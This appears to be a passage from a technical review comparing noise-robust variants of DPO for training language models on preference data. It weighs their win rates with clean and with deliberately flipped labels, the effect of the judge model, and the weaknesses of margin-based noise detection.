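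The main comparison used unaltered labels. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on up to four datasets and tested them on up to seven sets of prompts, giving 57 combinations. A reward model compared each answer with one from the same model trained with DPO, so a win rate of 50% means no difference from DPO. PLC-DPO had the highest mean win rate, at 60.5%, followed by rDPO at 55.5%.

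| Training data | PLC-DPO | rDPO | ROPO | Dr. DPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 60.7 | 45.4 | 59.6 | 50.2 | 48.0 |
| HH Golden | 74.3 | 78.9 | 39.0 | 52.7 | 50.4 |
| Nectar | 50.6 | 49.2 | 34.6 | 48.5 | 49.9 |
| ORPO-mix | 50.2 | 48.1 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 48.8 |
| All 57 combinations | 60.5 | 55.5 | 46.7 | 50.3 | 49.2 |

PLC-DPO's advantage comes entirely from two of the datasets, and rDPO's comes from HH Golden alone. There is also some doubt about which method "rDPO" refers to, because the list of baselines cites a paper on controlling response length for it.

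The measured win rate also depends on the judge. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO's win rate on the Vicuna prompts was 76.9% with the reward model as judge and 61.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rates were 61.4% and 56.8%, respectively.

PLC-DPO had no advantage on Nectar with the original labels, but it won 72.3% of comparisons on three benchmarks after 30% of the labels were randomly flipped. ROPO's win rate rose from 25.9% to 69.3% in the same test. A method can therefore help a lot on badly corrupted data but make no difference, or do harm, on a cleaner dataset.

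### How much is left on unaltered data?

The next table shows how many points each method's win rate was above DPO's in its tests.

| Method | Model and data | Unaltered labels | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROPO | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | +0.5 | +5.0 |
| ROPO | Mistral-7B, TL;DR | +16.0 | +26.2 |
| ROPO | Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | +22.0 | +44.0 |
| FA-DPO | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | −0.2 | +5.5 |
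| FA-DPO | Pythia-1B, HH Golden | +1.7 | +51.8 |
| rDPO | Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | +2.6 | +14.6 |
| UDPO | Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | +5.4 | +15.8 |
| UDPO | Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | +14.1 | +21.1 |

The gain is smaller on unaltered labels in every row, as expected if the methods correct wrong labels. The reweighting study on Llama-2-7B didn't report results on unaltered data.

Some gains on unaltered data are still large, but natural noise isn't the only possible cause. On unaltered TL;DR, Wang and colleagues measured a win rate of 72.2% for DPO and between 85.9% and 86.8% for IPO, rDPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO. IPO doesn't model label errors, yet it did as well as the methods that correct for them. Perhaps the DPO run overfitted or moved too far from its starting model, and any of the other four losses would have prevented that.

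rDPO's result on HH Golden points the same way. Its largest advantage in the comparison by Cho and colleagues was on a dataset built to have clearly better preferred responses, where there should be few wrong labels to correct. If the baseline was robust DPO, its larger updates are a likelier explanation than its correction for noise. A comparison at equal KL divergence from the starting model, or with several learning rates for each loss, would help to separate the two.

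The ranking of the older methods also changes from paper to paper. With 40% of TL;DR's labels flipped, IPO beat DPO by 13 points in Wang and colleagues' Llama experiments, but lost to it more often than it won in the reweighting study. rDPO beat DPO by 14.6 points on HH-RLHF in the same Llama experiments. Liang and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.6 points for Mistral on UltraFeedback, and they argue that rDPO tolerates noise only if ε is exactly right. In nearly every comparison, the paper's own method came first, which differences in tuning could partly explain.

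cDPO is the most consistent disappointment. It did worse than plain DPO on unaltered labels in most of these tests, including UltraFeedback with Mistral, where it scored 76.3% against 90.6%. This is what one would expect from a loss that shrinks margins without restoring what the noise removed.

### A right label on a poor response

Suppose a label correctly ranks the vague answer "A few minutes, it depends" above "Fifteen minutes". Nearly all these methods judge a pair by its implicit margin, which doesn't measure whether either response is good. Once the model has learned the pair, the margin is high and the methods treat the label as reliable. rDPO then pushes the model towards the vague answer harder than DPO does.

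Cho and colleagues count two equally bad responses as a tie, but their method detects ties from the margin, so it can't tell two bad responses from two good ones. In the reweighting method, the sum of implicit rewards is meant to reflect the pair's overall quality, but it too measures only change since the start of training. ROPO may make matters worse. Its third step marks a dataset response as better than the model's new one without checking that it is, so "Fifteen minutes" could end up preferred to "Six minutes, then cold water".

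Losses with a bounded margin limit the damage. In the earlier example with one adjustable number per answer, the excellent egg answer starts with a probability of 0.60. If β is 1 and every pair has the vague answer as preferred and the bad one as rejected, cDPO with an ε of 0.2 stops lowering the excellent answer's probability at 0.48. IPO stops at 0.56, while DPO has no stopping point. But a smaller β allows a larger change in probability for the same margin. At a β of 0.1, the excellent answer's probability would fall to 0.14 with IPO and 0.002 with cDPO. Methods that replace or remove poor responses, such as D²O and filtered DPO, address the problem more directly.

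Cho and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they trained on the original HH-RLHF. Every method they tested eventually made the model worse, which they attribute to training responses of lower quality than the starting model's own. PLC-DPO delayed the decline longest. About 45% of the way through training, its win rate on HH-RLHF prompts was 87.8%, compared with 62.0% to 73.8% for the others. The delay helps a developer who stops training early, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of poor responses from that of HH-RLHF's many wrong labels.

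### What the tests measured

Most of these experiments tested models on the task they had trained for. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues used film reviews and HH-RLHF prompts, and Wang and colleagues evaluated dialogue and summaries with prompts from the training datasets' domains. Liang and colleagues tested a little further from the training data, using AlpacaEval to evaluate models trained on UltraFeedback and Alpaca data.

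Cho and colleagues ran the broadest test of conversational ability, with prompts from AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and other sets the models hadn't trained on, but its main scores all measure preferences between answers. None of the six papers includes IFEval or MMLU in its main results, so a decline in the ability to follow exact instructions, like Tülu's in the experiment by Pan, Cai and colleagues, could have gone unnoticed.
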